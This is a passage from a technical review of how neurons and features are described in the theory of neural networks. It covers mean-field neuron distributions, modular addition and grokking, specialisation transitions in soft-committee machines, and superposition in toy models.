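The experiment has two limits as a test of the distribution view. It covers the Gaussian phase and the start of the mixture, but not the third phase, and the formula for S(Φ) holds only up to the transition and slightly beyond it. The histograms also pool all the neurons of all the networks, which makes 140,000 overlaps at the base size. If 1% of these lay near 1, the histogram would look the same whether each network had about seven specialised neurons, as the theory predicts, or two networks had only specialised neurons and the other 198 had none.

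A further experiment used 600 examples and networks of 2,800, 1,400 and 700 neurons. The outer peaks appeared as the width fell, and the narrowest networks showed the sudden late drop in test error known as grokking. So the peaks depend on how width grows relative to the input dimension, the noise and the size of the outgoing weights, rather than on infinite width as such.

The group's later work makes this dependence explicit. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, give each neuron one of a few simple patterns, such as "Gaussian" or "specialised", and look for the cheapest combination. With M specialised neurons out of N, the cost is roughly

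M·d + N/M

The first term is the penalty for specialising M neurons, and the second is the penalty for reading the feature from such a small part of the layer. Their sum is smallest at M = √(N/d). In two-layer networks learning a cubic target, the measured number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted.

Ignoring constants, a layer with 100 inputs would have about 10 specialised neurons at a width of 10,000 and about 100 at a width of a million, so their share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. These networks use standard scaling, not mean-field scaling. In the infinite-width limit the peak would have no mass, so a theory that keeps it has to count neurons as well as take limits. For a sparse-parity task with ReLU neurons, the same method predicts a fixed number of specialised neurons at any width. Rubin and colleagues leave the interaction of many features, as in superposition,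 to future work.

### How waves emerge from modular addition

The second task in the 2023 paper is modular addition, which has many features instead of one. The sum wraps around at a number P, so 300 + 200 = 99 when P = 401. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and the input doesn't encode that 7 comes after 6. A neuron therefore has two lists of P incoming weights, one list for each number being added.

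Interpretability researchers had already found that trained networks use waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the algorithm: the first layer represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, the neurons combine these into waves that depend on the sum, and the output adds those waves so that their total peaks at the right answer.

One neuron with a squaring nonlinearity shows how this works. Let ω = 2πk/P for a frequency k, and let the neuron respond to the numbers n and m with

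[cos(ωn + s) + cos(ωm + s)]²

where s is the wave's phase, or shift. Multiplying this out gives, among other terms, cos(ω(n + m) + 2s). If the neuron's outgoing weight for a candidate answer j is cos(ωj + 2s), the product contains ½cos(ω(n + m − j)), which is largest when j is the correct sum. Most of the other terms depend on s and cancel when the layer has many neurons with evenly spread phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, calculate what is left over. With every frequency present and the phases balanced, there are false peaks at 2n and 2m, half as high as the true one.

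The cancellation supports the distribution view. A single neuron's contribution is badly biased, and the algorithm works because of how many neurons there are at each frequency and how their phases are spread, which are both properties of the distribution.

Rubin and colleagues derive the waves without inspecting a trained network. They use the complete table of P² sums as training data. Adding a constant to either number, and adjusting the answer to match, gives the same table. Because of this symmetry, the kernel's natural components must be waves. When P is prime, multiplying both numbers by a constant also preserves the table, which makes all the nonzero frequencies equivalent. The network therefore learns them equally well, and one number r, the fraction of the target it has not yet learned, describes the entire error.

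The two self-consistency equations then reduce to a single equation for r. With w_k and v_k for the strength of frequency k in a neuron's two lists of weights, the action is

S = Σ_k P { ½(|w_k|² + |v_k|²) − u r² |w_k|²|v_k|² } + Γ

where u is now 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴) and Γ is an additional weight penalty. The product |w_k|²|v_k|² rewards a neuron for carrying the same frequency in both lists, which the algorithm needs.

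For N = 1,000 and P = 401, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the unlearned fraction r drops from 1 to about 0.7.

### What the calculation establishes

Dmitry and Lauren describe this theory as a complete explanation of the modular-addition network, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", and say it predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking happens. In a shorter post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob writes that experiments confirm the prediction that each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from a fixed distribution.

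The paper supports a narrower claim. Rubin and colleagues trained networks only on the cubic teacher. For modular addition, they solved the equation for r numerically, and they note that the result is consistent with the cosine-shaped weights in networks that Andrey Gromov had trained. Their calculation varies the noise and uses the whole addition table. Because no sums are held out, there is no gap between training and test error and no data fraction to predict.

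The squaring nonlinearity matters less than it might seem. He and colleagues trained networks with ReLU neurons, then replaced the ReLU with x² without retraining, and the networks still got every answer right. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks with x² neurons learn to generalise on this task.

The extra penalty Γ is more troublesome. Some such term is needed because the reward grows as the fourth power of the weights and would otherwise eventually overwhelm the ordinary penalty, which grows as the square. Rubin and colleagues choose to penalize the sixth power of each frequency's strength. This choice makes S a sum of independent parts, one for each frequency, so whether a neuron carries frequency 3 does not affect whether it also carries frequency 7.

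With P = 401, there are 200 distinct frequencies. If a neuron carries each with probability 1/200, it carries one on average, but about 37% of neurons carry none and 26% carry two or more. In the third phase, where the nonzero peak dominates at every frequency, almost every neuron carries almost all 200.

Trained networks look quite different. He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons with P = 23, and every neuron settled on a single frequency, with all 11 frequencies covered between them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) summarises a related proof by Morwani and colleagues for wide networks with squaring neurons. Among such networks of fixed size, under a particular measure of size, those that separate right from wrong answers by the largest margin have one frequency per neuron and use every frequency.

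The reward term in the action already favours one frequency per neuron if the neuron has a limited budget of weight. If the budget for each list is E and the neuron divides it equally among K frequencies, the reward is proportional to K × (E/K)² = E²/K, so a neuron with two frequencies gets half the reward of a neuron with one. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) similarly concludes that neurons of fixed total size specialise to single frequencies from almost any starting point. The special penalty removes this competition between frequencies because it limits each one separately.

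Rubin and colleagues use an approximate method to study a more natural penalty, on the sixth power of the ordinary weights, and report qualitatively similar results. This penalty would restore some of the competition because it is larger for neurons that mix frequencies. At the same mean-square size, a sum of many waves has a mean sixth power up to six times that of a single wave.

A layer can add correctly even when every neuron carries every frequency. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, prove that with squaring neurons the squared error on this task depends only on the neuron distribution, through averages of products of three wave strengths, two incoming and one outgoing. The error is zero if each average is 1 when all three waves have the same frequency and the incoming two are from different incoming lists, and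 0 in all other cases. In the wide limit, neurons with one frequency each and random phases meet this condition, and so do neurons with every frequency, provided the phases of different frequencies are independent.

The distribution contains the frequencies in both cases, but each frequency has its own neurons only in the first. There, an interpretability researcher could remove frequency 3 by deleting its neurons. In the second case, deleting any neuron would weaken all the frequencies slightly. Knowing what the layer computes is not enough to tell the two distributions apart, and the special penalty in the 2023 calculation selects the one that trained networks do not show.

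Wang and Wang also study how the distribution changes during training and prove that the averages evolve independently of each other. The proof relies on a rotational symmetry in the training equations that networks do not have by default, so it does not explain why ordinary training leads to single-frequency neurons.

### Why a neuron ends up with its frequency

He and colleagues explain this by following neurons one at a time. They start from small random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. At this stage the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so neurons barely affect one another. Let A and B be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. He and colleagues derive, for squaring neurons and the complete addition table,

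dA/dt ≈ 2P·A·B·cos D

dB/dt ≈ P·A²·cos D

where D is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. The algorithm needs D = 0, and training rotates the phases towards it.

Larger strengths grow faster and also speed up the alignment of the phases, which accelerates growth further. If two frequencies start with equal strength, one with D = 10° and the other with D = 80°, the first initially grows more than five times as fast and soon dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

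They present their work as filling a gap left by mean-field accounts, and it does answer a question those accounts leave open. The distribution can give the share of neurons at frequency 3, but explaining why neuron 17 is one of them requires that neuron's initial weights.

The two accounts are compatible, however, because the lottery determines each neuron's frequency and phase, and averaging over the random initial weights gives the distribution. All 11 frequencies are equivalent, so each neuron has an equal chance of ending up at any of them. Among 512 neurons, about 47 should end up at any given frequency, give or take 7, and the chance that some frequency gets no neurons is negligible. He and colleagues use the same reasoning for the phases. They prove that, as the number of neurons goes to infinity, the incoming phases stay uniformly spread and each outgoing phase becomes twice the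 incoming one.

Training does not always leave a neuron with one dominant frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers one ReLU neuron that trains alone. From some starting weights, the neuron responds to only one pair of numbers. Training then makes it permanently inactive, and its weights freeze with their energy divided equally among all the frequencies. Such starting weights have a positive probability under Gaussian initialisation. The result doesn't contradict He and colleagues, who start from much smaller weights and analyse squaring neurons, but it means that single-frequency peaks depend on the initialisation. With a different initialisation, the distribution might also contain a group of dead neurons.

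### What the distribution says about one network

For the networks of He and colleagues, the distribution over neurons contains nearly everything an interpretability researcher would want to know. It gives the frequencies, the relation between incoming and outgoing phases, and the approximate number of neurons in each group. Anyone with the trained weights can then inspect them to find the members of each group. Much of this depends on having about 47 neurons per frequency. Vaintrob notes that when neurons are few compared with P, the simplest mean-field prediction needs correction terms.

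Summary numbers for a layer can also show that features are forming. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons with P = 31 and measured the share of the neurons' activity that depends only on the sum of the two inputs. While the training error barely changed, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%. The share can be computed without neuron labels, but it also stays the same when the responses are rotated, so it shows that the layer has the feature but not which neurons carry it.

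A network that uses only some of the available features is a harder case. *Grokking Can Be Steered* ranks the frequencies in networks with P = 31 by their strength in the first layer, then keeps or removes the strongest. These networks rely on a small set of the 15 available frequencies. Suppose each network uses five. Multiplying both input numbers by a constant turns one such set into another that is equally likely, and no frequency is favoured. The neuron distribution averaged over many runs would then have 15 equal peaks, even though each network had only five.

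Two neurons drawn from one of these networks would then share a frequency with probability 1/5, compared with 1/15 for neurons drawn from different networks. The neurons could still be independent given their own network's background, as Dmitry and Lauren assume, but the background would differ from run to run. They write that the self-consistency equation has a unique solution in many cases of interest. In those cases, every sufficiently wide network ends up with the same distribution. Here the equation would have several solutions, and their average would describe none of the trained networks.

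## The view that the theory must change once neurons specialise

In the 1990s, statistical physicists had already encountered the problem of several equivalent solutions in networks with as few as two hidden neurons. When data are scarce, all the neurons in these models behave alike, so one set of statistics describes them all. Beyond a certain amount of data, different neurons learn different features and that description fails.

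### Overlaps with a teacher network

The setting has a teacher and a student, like the cubic task of Rubin and colleagues, except that the teacher is itself a network with K hidden neurons. The student has the same form and learns from the teacher's outputs on random inputs. The review *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) credits such models with results that rigorous mathematics could not reach at the time. These models also suit the question of features, because a theorist knows that the features to find are the weight vectors of the teacher's neurons.

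The simplest version with smooth neurons is the soft-committee machine,

f(x) = (1/√K) Σᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√d)

where d is the number of inputs and g is an S-shaped function. All the outgoing weights are equal, so training changes only the incoming weights wᵢ. The teacher has weight vectors w*ⱼ at right angles to one another, and every vector has length √d. The overlap wᵢ·w*ⱼ/d is then 1 if a student neuron matches a teacher neuron exactly, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

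Three order parameters describe the student if its neurons all behave in the same way:

- R is the overlap of a student neuron with its own teacher neuron.
- S is its overlap with each of the other teacher neurons.
- C is the overlap between two student neurons.

The student is unspecialised if R = S, because every student neuron then averages all the teacher neurons, and specialised if R is greater than S. Which teacher neuron counts as a student neuron's "own" is arbitrary, since there are K! ways to pair student and teacher neurons.

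This is a different limit from the one Mei and colleagues studied, because d must be large but K can be as small as 2. Each overlap is a sum over d input coordinates, so it approaches a definite value as d grows, even when there are too few neurons to form a smooth distribution.

### Why scarce data favour the symmetric state

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) solves this model for very noisy training, which physicists call the high-temperature limit. The overlaps settle where they minimise

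F = αKε − s

Here ε is the error on new examples, and α is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. The entropy s measures how many settings of the student's weights have the given overlaps. For this model

ε = 1/3 + ((K − 1)/π) [arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2)] − (2/π) arcsin(R/2)

s = ½ ln[1 + (K − 1)C − (R + (K − 1)S)²] + ((K − 1)/2) ln[1 − C − (R − S)²]

With two neurons and all overlaps at zero, the error is 0.333. It falls to 0.012 with R = S = ½ and C = 0, although neither student neuron matches one teacher neuron more than the other. The S-shaped function is almost linear near zero, and the linear part of the teacher's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. The student neurons can reproduce that sum without either one matching a teacher neuron.

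Specialising removes the small error that remains, but it also lowers the entropy s. The last term of s is largest when R = S, because many more weight settings fit an average than a particular match. Suppose K = 2, C = 0 and R + S stays at 0.96. Moving from R = S = 0.48 to R = 0.73 and S = 0.23 lowers the error by 0.0026 and the entropy by 0.144. At α = 10, the reduction in error contributes 2 × 10 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.05, less than the loss of entropy. At α = 40 it contributes 0.21, which is more than the loss, so the symmetric state is no longer the best.

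The benefit comes entirely from the curvature of g. If g were linear, the error would depend on R and S only through their sum. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) shows that networks with linear neurons never specialise, however much data they have.

### A kink or a jump

For K = 2, Biehl and colleagues find that R = S up to α ≈ 23.7. Above this value, R − S grows continuously from zero as the square root of the distance from the transition, where the error curve has a kink. Comparisons with other results have to account for the unit, because α here is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 100, α = 23.7 means 2,370 examples per weight.

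For K = 3 or more, the transition is discontinuous. With five neurons, a specialised state first appears at α ≈ 44.3, but the unspecialised state still has the lower F. The specialised state has the lower F from 46.6 onwards, and the error of the lowest-F state drops suddenly at that point. The unspecialised state remains a local minimum until 62.8, so a network can stay stuck in it well past 46.6.

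Biehl and colleagues trace the difference to a symmetry. With two neurons, exchanging R and S leaves F unchanged, so small positive and negative values of R − S are equally good. With three or more, a student neuron has one teacher neuron of its own and several others, and the exchange does change F. Expanding the arcsines shows where this enters. If the total overlap R + (K − 1)S stays fixed, the reduction in error contains a term proportional to

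(K − 1)(K − 2)(R − S)³/K²

which vanishes for K = 2. For larger K, this term can make strong specialisation worthwhile while weak specialisation still costs more than it gains.

Biehl and colleagues tested this account in simulations with 50 inputs and a moderately low temperature. The student–teacher overlaps behaved as predicted on both sides of the transition. With four neurons, S-type overlaps were about three times as common as R-type ones, as expected if each student neuron matches one teacher neuron and not the other three.

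### ReLU neurons specialise gradually

The jump is not a general property of wide committees. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, study the same model with ReLU neurons, for large K that is still small compared with d. They find a continuous transition at

P/(dK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

where P is the number of examples and β is one over the temperature. Without training noise, the right-hand side is about 0.57 examples per weight. The error stays flat at 0.091 up to the transition and then falls steadily.

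The reason is how a small amount of specialisation, Δ = R − S, changes the entropy and the error in the high-temperature limit. With either nonlinearity, it lowers the entropy per neuron by about Δ²/2. In a ReLU layer, it lowers the error by Δ²/(4π), and α times this reduction exceeds the entropy loss as soon as α passes 2π. In a large committee of S-shaped neurons, it lowers the error by only about Δ³/(24π). However large α is, αΔ³/(24π) is smaller than Δ²/2 when Δ is small enough, so the unspecialised state stays locally stable and the network has to cross a barrier to leave it. The best state for this committee changes at α ≈ 69.1, where R − S jumps from zero to about 0.75.

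An earlier paper by Afanah and Rosenow, *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), reports that the error curves for 10 and for a million ReLU neurons coincide beyond the transition. Neither this result nor the 2026 calculation rules out neurons specialising at different times. The 2026 calculation assumes that all neurons have the same R and S, and it describes the state where training settles but not how training gets there.

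### One matrix for both states

All the overlaps between student and teacher neurons fit in a K × K matrix q. For large committees, Aubin and colleagues look for solutions of the form

q = q_d I + (q_a/K) 11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Every entry off the diagonal is q_a/K, which corresponds to S. Every entry on the diagonal is q_d + q_a/K, which corresponds to R. So q_d is simply R − S.

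If q_d = 0, all the rows of the matrix are the same. If q_a = 1 as well, the student has learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors perfectly but nothing about the individual vectors. If q_d is greater than 0, each row has one larger entry, which identifies that neuron's match.

This form assumes that relabelling the student's and the teacher's neurons together leaves q unchanged, which physicists call committee symmetry. The assumption is compatible with specialisation. Relabelling the student's neurons alone reorders the rows of q, which makes no difference when q_d = 0 but gives a different matrix when q_d is positive. There are K! such matrices with the same error, and physicists call it symmetry breaking when a trained network settles into one of them.

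Averaging over the K! possibilities would hide the specialisation, as other averages over training runs do. For example, if there are three neurons, with R = 0.9 and S = 0.05, every entry of the average matrix is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or one third, as in an unspecialised network.

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, use a broader definition. They call a student unspecialised if it has learned only the sum of the teacher's vectors, and specialised if it has learned anything that separates them. This requires much less than one neuron per feature. For example, a student that can tell the first of three teacher neurons from the other two counts as specialised, even if it cannot tell those two apart.

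### Plateaus during training

The transitions occur as the amount of data grows, and a training run need not follow them. But a similar pattern appears over training time. Saad and Solla described it in 1995 for online learning, in which the network sees each example only once. The error stalls on a plateau before it falls further. Biehl and colleagues regard these plateaus as the counterpart of their transitions, because both come from the same permutation symmetry.

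Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, compared the theory's predictions with stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set, using 10 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and five examples per weight. The runs paused on plateaus, where the training and test errors agreed well with the predicted specialised and unspecialised states if the learning rate was small enough. The theory could not predict when a run would move from one state to the other, because the position of the transition depends on the kind of noise in training.

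Some algorithms may not reach the specialised solution in a reasonable time. Aubin and colleagues study committees whose neurons and output are all binary. With two neurons and Gaussian weights, specialisation begins continuously at 2.04 examples per input dimension, and an efficient algorithm called approximate message passing achieves it. In large committees, a specialised solution appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the best one at 7.65, but message passing stays at the unspecialised solution, with an error of about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. To specialise in a committee of K neurons, it needs at least on the order of K² examples per input dimension, although on the order of K would be enough in principle.

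Defilippis and colleagues explain how the nonlinearity g controls this gap. When an algorithm searches for one teacher neuron, the contributions of the other K − 1 act as noise. They measure how badly this noise hides the signal with an exponent b, the smallest whole number for which the average of g(z)ᵇ(z² − 1) over a standard Gaussian z is not zero. For ReLU neurons, b is 1, and message passing specialises once the number of examples per input dimension is of order K. For an S-shaped function like the one in Biehl and colleagues' model, b is 2, and message passing remains unspecialised at least until the number of examples per input dimension grows as K^(3/2).

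Defilippis and colleagues prove that the true requirement is Kᵇ for functions that are symmetric about zero, but leave open whether this holds in general. For S-shaped neurons the requirement would be K², and Biehl and colleagues' limit of stability also grows as K². With 100 neurons, K² is 100 times K, ignoring constants. So even a correct theory of the best solution can predict specialised neurons in a network whose training never produces them.

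### Distinct neurons need not match distinct features

R and S compare the student with the teacher but do not measure another kind of symmetry breaking, in which the student's neurons become different from one another. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, separate the two kinds of symmetry breaking in a restricted Boltzmann machine. This network learns the probability distribution of unlabelled data, using a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units for features.

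The teacher has two hidden units, each with its own list of +1 and −1 weights. The student has to infer both lists from samples the teacher generates. If the lists have an overlap of 0.3, they agree at 65% of positions.

Four quantities keep track of what the student has learned. T is the overlap of an inferred list with its own teacher list, and τ is its overlap with the other one. The remaining two compare students drawn independently from all those that fit the data: Q is the overlap of a hidden unit with the same unit in another student, and r is its overlap with the other unit there. After learning begins, the student passes through three stages as the data increase:

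| Stage | Student units | Match with the teacher | What the student has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q = r | T = τ | What the two teacher lists have in common |
| 2 | Q ≠ r | T = τ | That there are two different lists, without a settled match |
| 3 | Q ≠ r | T ≠ τ | Which list belongs to which unit, up to a swap |

Both symmetry-breaking transitions are continuous. At a fixed noise level, learning begins at about 0.596 samples per visible unit when the overlap is 0.3. It begins earlier, at 0.334, when the overlap is 0.8, because the lists have more in common. But a larger overlap also widens the gap between the start of learning and the point where the permutation symmetry breaks, because the lists are harder to tell apart.

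Ahr and colleagues had found something similar to the second stage in large soft-committee machines. At low temperature and with enough data, the neurons begin to take on separate roles that are consistent across students trained on the same examples. R still equals S, so no neuron has come to match a particular teacher neuron. The error on new examples does not improve, and the training error rises slightly. Ahr and colleagues warn that their calculation may describe this transition incompletely. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat differences between neurons as evidence that each represents a real feature of the task.

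In the 2024/25 doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault finds that when a student has more hidden units than its teacher, only some of the student's units end up correlated with the teacher's. A single R for the whole layer would then mix units that have learned a feature with units that have not, so a theory of this student needs at least one set of overlaps for each group.

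### Layers that grow with the input

All of the committees above have few neurons compared with inputs. Modern networks often have similar numbers of each, and Barbier's group has extended the theory to that case. They let the number of hidden neurons grow in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d², so that the number of examples stays comparable to the number of weights.

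In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find a discontinuous transition between two phases. In the first, which they call universal, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error does not depend on the distribution those weights were drawn from. In the second, student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and the error falls faster as data increase.

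Whether the neurons specialise one by one depends on their outgoing weights. A follow-up, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), predicts that if the teacher's outgoing weights are all equal, almost all the neurons specialise together in a single transition. If the weights differ, the neurons with the largest weights specialise first, because their features affect the answers most and can be detected with less data.

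One of their examples has 150 inputs, 75 hidden neurons and outgoing weights of ±1.34 and ±0.45. As the amount of training data grows, the student first aligns with the teacher neurons of weight ±1.34, and aligns with the others only when there is more data. If the outgoing weights vary continuously, there is an endless sequence of such transitions. However, the transitions are ordered by the amount of data, and the theory does not describe how the neurons change during a training run.

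Barbier and colleagues describe this by replacing the single overlap with a function Q(v), which gives the overlap for teacher neurons with outgoing weight v. Q(v) can be well above zero for strong features and exactly zero for weak ones in the same network, so any single number for the layer would misdescribe both groups.

The symmetry that holds back specialisation is also larger here than permutation symmetry. In the universal phase, the student learns mainly the matrix

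Σⱼ vⱼ w*ⱼ w*ⱼᵀ

where vⱼ is a teacher neuron's outgoing weight. If all the vⱼ are equal, rotating the space of neurons leaves this matrix unchanged, just as it leaves a kernel unchanged. For 75 neurons, such rotations have 2,775 free parameters, while the logarithm of the number of orderings, 75!, is only about 252. As the layer grows, the orderings become negligible by comparison. The student therefore has to learn which axes the neurons lie on, and it can do so only from the parts of the nonlinearity beyond the quadratic term.

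Simulations support the predicted errors but also show that the specialised solution can be hard to reach. For ReLU neurons with equal outgoing weights, a sampling algorithm that started at the teacher's weights stayed specialised, while one that started at random weights remained on the universal curve. In some cases ordinary training found the specialised solution, but the time this took grew exponentially with d. The experiments were inconclusive for outgoing weights drawn from a Gaussian.

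### Separate order parameters for separate features

In the committee machine, breaking the permutation symmetry does not change the mean-field equations. Aubin and colleagues obtain the specialised and unspecialised states as two solutions of one self-consistent equation for the matrix q. Setting all the entries of q equal reduces it to a single overlap, and this shortcut fails at the transition. With q_d as a second variable, the same equation predicts both the transition and the error beyond it.

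The number of variables a theory needs depends on how many kinds of feature the network treats differently. If the teacher neurons are equivalent, the theory needs only R, S and C for any K. If they differ in strength, it needs an overlap for each strength, and if the student is oversized, it needs separate variables for the student's matched and unmatched units. In the mixture phases in modular addition, a single distribution with several peaks described specialisation instead.

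Barbier and colleagues do find a limit to mean-field methods themselves. They conclude that the usual reduction to one variable in an average environment is not enough when width grows with input size, so they combine it with a calculation for whole matrices. They do not expect the resulting formulas to be exact. The matrix calculation handles the rotational freedom that the student has before its neurons specialise, so specialisation is not the source of the difficulty.

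A more practical limit is that computing R, S and Q(v) requires the teacher's weights. These quantities show whether a network has found features that the theorist already knows, but the theorist has no list of such features for a network trained on text or images. Comparisons between students, like those of Hou and colleagues, need no teacher and can reveal that neurons have taken on consistent, distinct roles. These comparisons cannot establish that the roles correspond to features of the task, as the unspecialised students of Ahr and colleagues show.

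## The view that features, not neurons, are the right unit

When a committee machine specialises, each student neuron matches one teacher neuron. A layer that represents 3,000 features with 1,000 neurons has too few neurons for a one-to-one match. On this view, theorists should describe such a layer by its feature directions and the interference between them, and treat the neurons only as coordinates.

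### More features than neurons

Suppose a layer has N neurons and represents F features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, start from a common assumption in interpretability research, that the layer's responses are approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ Σⱼ xⱼ vⱼ

Here xⱼ is the strength of feature j on the current input, and vⱼ is the feature's direction, a list of N numbers, one per neuron. If F is larger than N, some neurons must respond to several features. Neuroscientists have found something similar in the brain, where one neuron responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

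Features can share neurons in this way only if few of them are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by placing the colours red, green and blue along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (one-third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as salmon (full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue), so later layers receive the same input for both. If no colour contains more than two of the three components, every point corresponds to exactly one colour.

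However, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, neurons that respond to several features are not enough to show superposition. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both inputs, but the two response directions remain at right angles, so features along them wouldn't interfere. The directions are still a better description than the neurons, so the fourth view doesn't depend entirely on superposition.

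Features are also harder to separate from neurons than this view suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) find it difficult to define a feature, and their working definition is a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. They picture a real network as a noisy simulation of that larger one.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted an unambiguous case of superposition, so they used artificial data in which the features are known. Each input is a list of F features. A feature is zero with some probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to N numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

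h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping only the N most important features.

The smallest example of superposition has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs. If the unit represents only the first feature, the network misses the second on 5% of inputs. If the two features instead have weights 1 and −1, then when only one is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero. The network makes mistakes only when both are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. Superposition is worthwhile here because the features are rare.

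With more features, the directions formed regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |vᵢ|² / Σⱼ (v̂ᵢ·vⱼ)²

where v̂ᵢ is vᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has D = ½, each feature in a triangle has ⅔, and each feature in a pentagon has ⅖.

Because the hidden layer of this model has no nonlinearity, the output depends on W only through WᵀW. Like a kernel, the output stays the same when the hidden responses rotate. The hidden units are therefore no more meaningful than any other set of axes, and Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes that are special. The model shows that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it does not show that neurons are the wrong unit in an ordinary layer.

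Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In networks with 10 features and five neurons, many neurons then represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. A weakness of this variant is that the task doesn't need the hidden ReLU, and the networks bypass it where they can. They therefore trained other networks to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and features again lined up with neurons.

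### Interference in the infinite-width limit

Interference between two features comes from the overlap of their directions. Write vᵢⱼ for neuron i's entry in the direction of feature j, and let uᵢⱼ = √N vᵢⱼ, so that a neuron's weights stay the same typical size at any width. The overlap is then

vⱼ·vₖ = Σᵢ vᵢⱼ vᵢₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ uᵢₖ = ∫ uⱼ uₖ ρ(du)

Each overlap is an average over the neuron distribution ρ, so for a finite layer ρ determines every overlap exactly, even when no neuron represents just one feature.

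Suppose every entry vᵢⱼ is +1/√N or −1/√N at random. Each product in the sum is then +1/N or −1/N, so the average overlap is zero. A typical overlap has size √N × 1/N = 1/√N, or about 0.03 when N = 1,024. If N goes to infinity while F stays fixed, every overlap vanishes and all the features are at right angles. The usual mean-field limit thus removes the interference that defines superposition. This is expected, because the layer eventually has more neurons than features, so features no longer have to share neurons.

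A different limit keeps F/N fixed, so the number of features grows with the layer. Each overlap still shrinks, but each feature now overlaps with more others. One feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about (F − 1)/N, which stays close to 3 if there are three features per neuron.

Better-chosen directions help only a little. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the Welch–Rankin bound, according to which the largest overlap between unit-length directions is at least

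√[(F − N) / (N(F − 1))]

For 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons this is 0.026, not far below the 0.031 that is typical of random directions.

In this second limit, averaging over the random distribution that the neurons are drawn from is misleading. The average overlap is exactly zero for every pair of features, which would require 3,072 independent directions, but 1,024 neurons can produce at most 1,024. Although the average is accurate to about 0.03 for any one pair, it is badly wrong for the table of overlaps as a whole.

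### Features as the particles

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) solve a version of the toy model in the fixed-ratio limit. All the features in their data have the same statistics, so relabelling the features leaves the problem unchanged. The permutation symmetry here applies to features instead of neurons.

They find that the output for feature i in a large trained network is approximately

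ReLU(a(xᵢ + νᵢ) + b)

where νᵢ is the interference from all the other features. It is a sum of many small terms, so it behaves like Gaussian noise with some typical size σ. The multiplier a and the constant b are nearly the same for every feature. In one trained network, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18, and both varied by only about 0.01.

The average error therefore depends on only three numbers, a, b and σ. To check this, Cowsik and colleagues built artificial weights in a regular pattern resembling a Persian rug. The individual overlaps differed greatly from those of a trained network, but the error was essentially the same. This is effectively a mean-field theory, because each feature responds only to the combined effect of the others.

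The theory doesn't describe individual features, and Cowsik and colleagues call the individual overlaps irrelevant microscopic information. They are irrelevant to the average error on random inputs, but they matter when someone chooses the inputs. Suppose the directions are random, N = 1,024, and 32 features are active at strength 1. If the active features are chosen at random, their interference with an absent feature is typically √32 × 0.031, or about 0.18. If someone picks 32 features that all overlap positively with the absent one, the interference is about 32 × 0.031 = 1, and the absent feature appears to be fully active.

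The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues contain the same gap. If the active features are random, the network can identify up to order N/log F of them. It is guaranteed to identify every possible set only up to order √N active features, even when the feature directions are spread as well as possible. Ignoring constants, these limits are about 130 and 32 active features for the layer described above.

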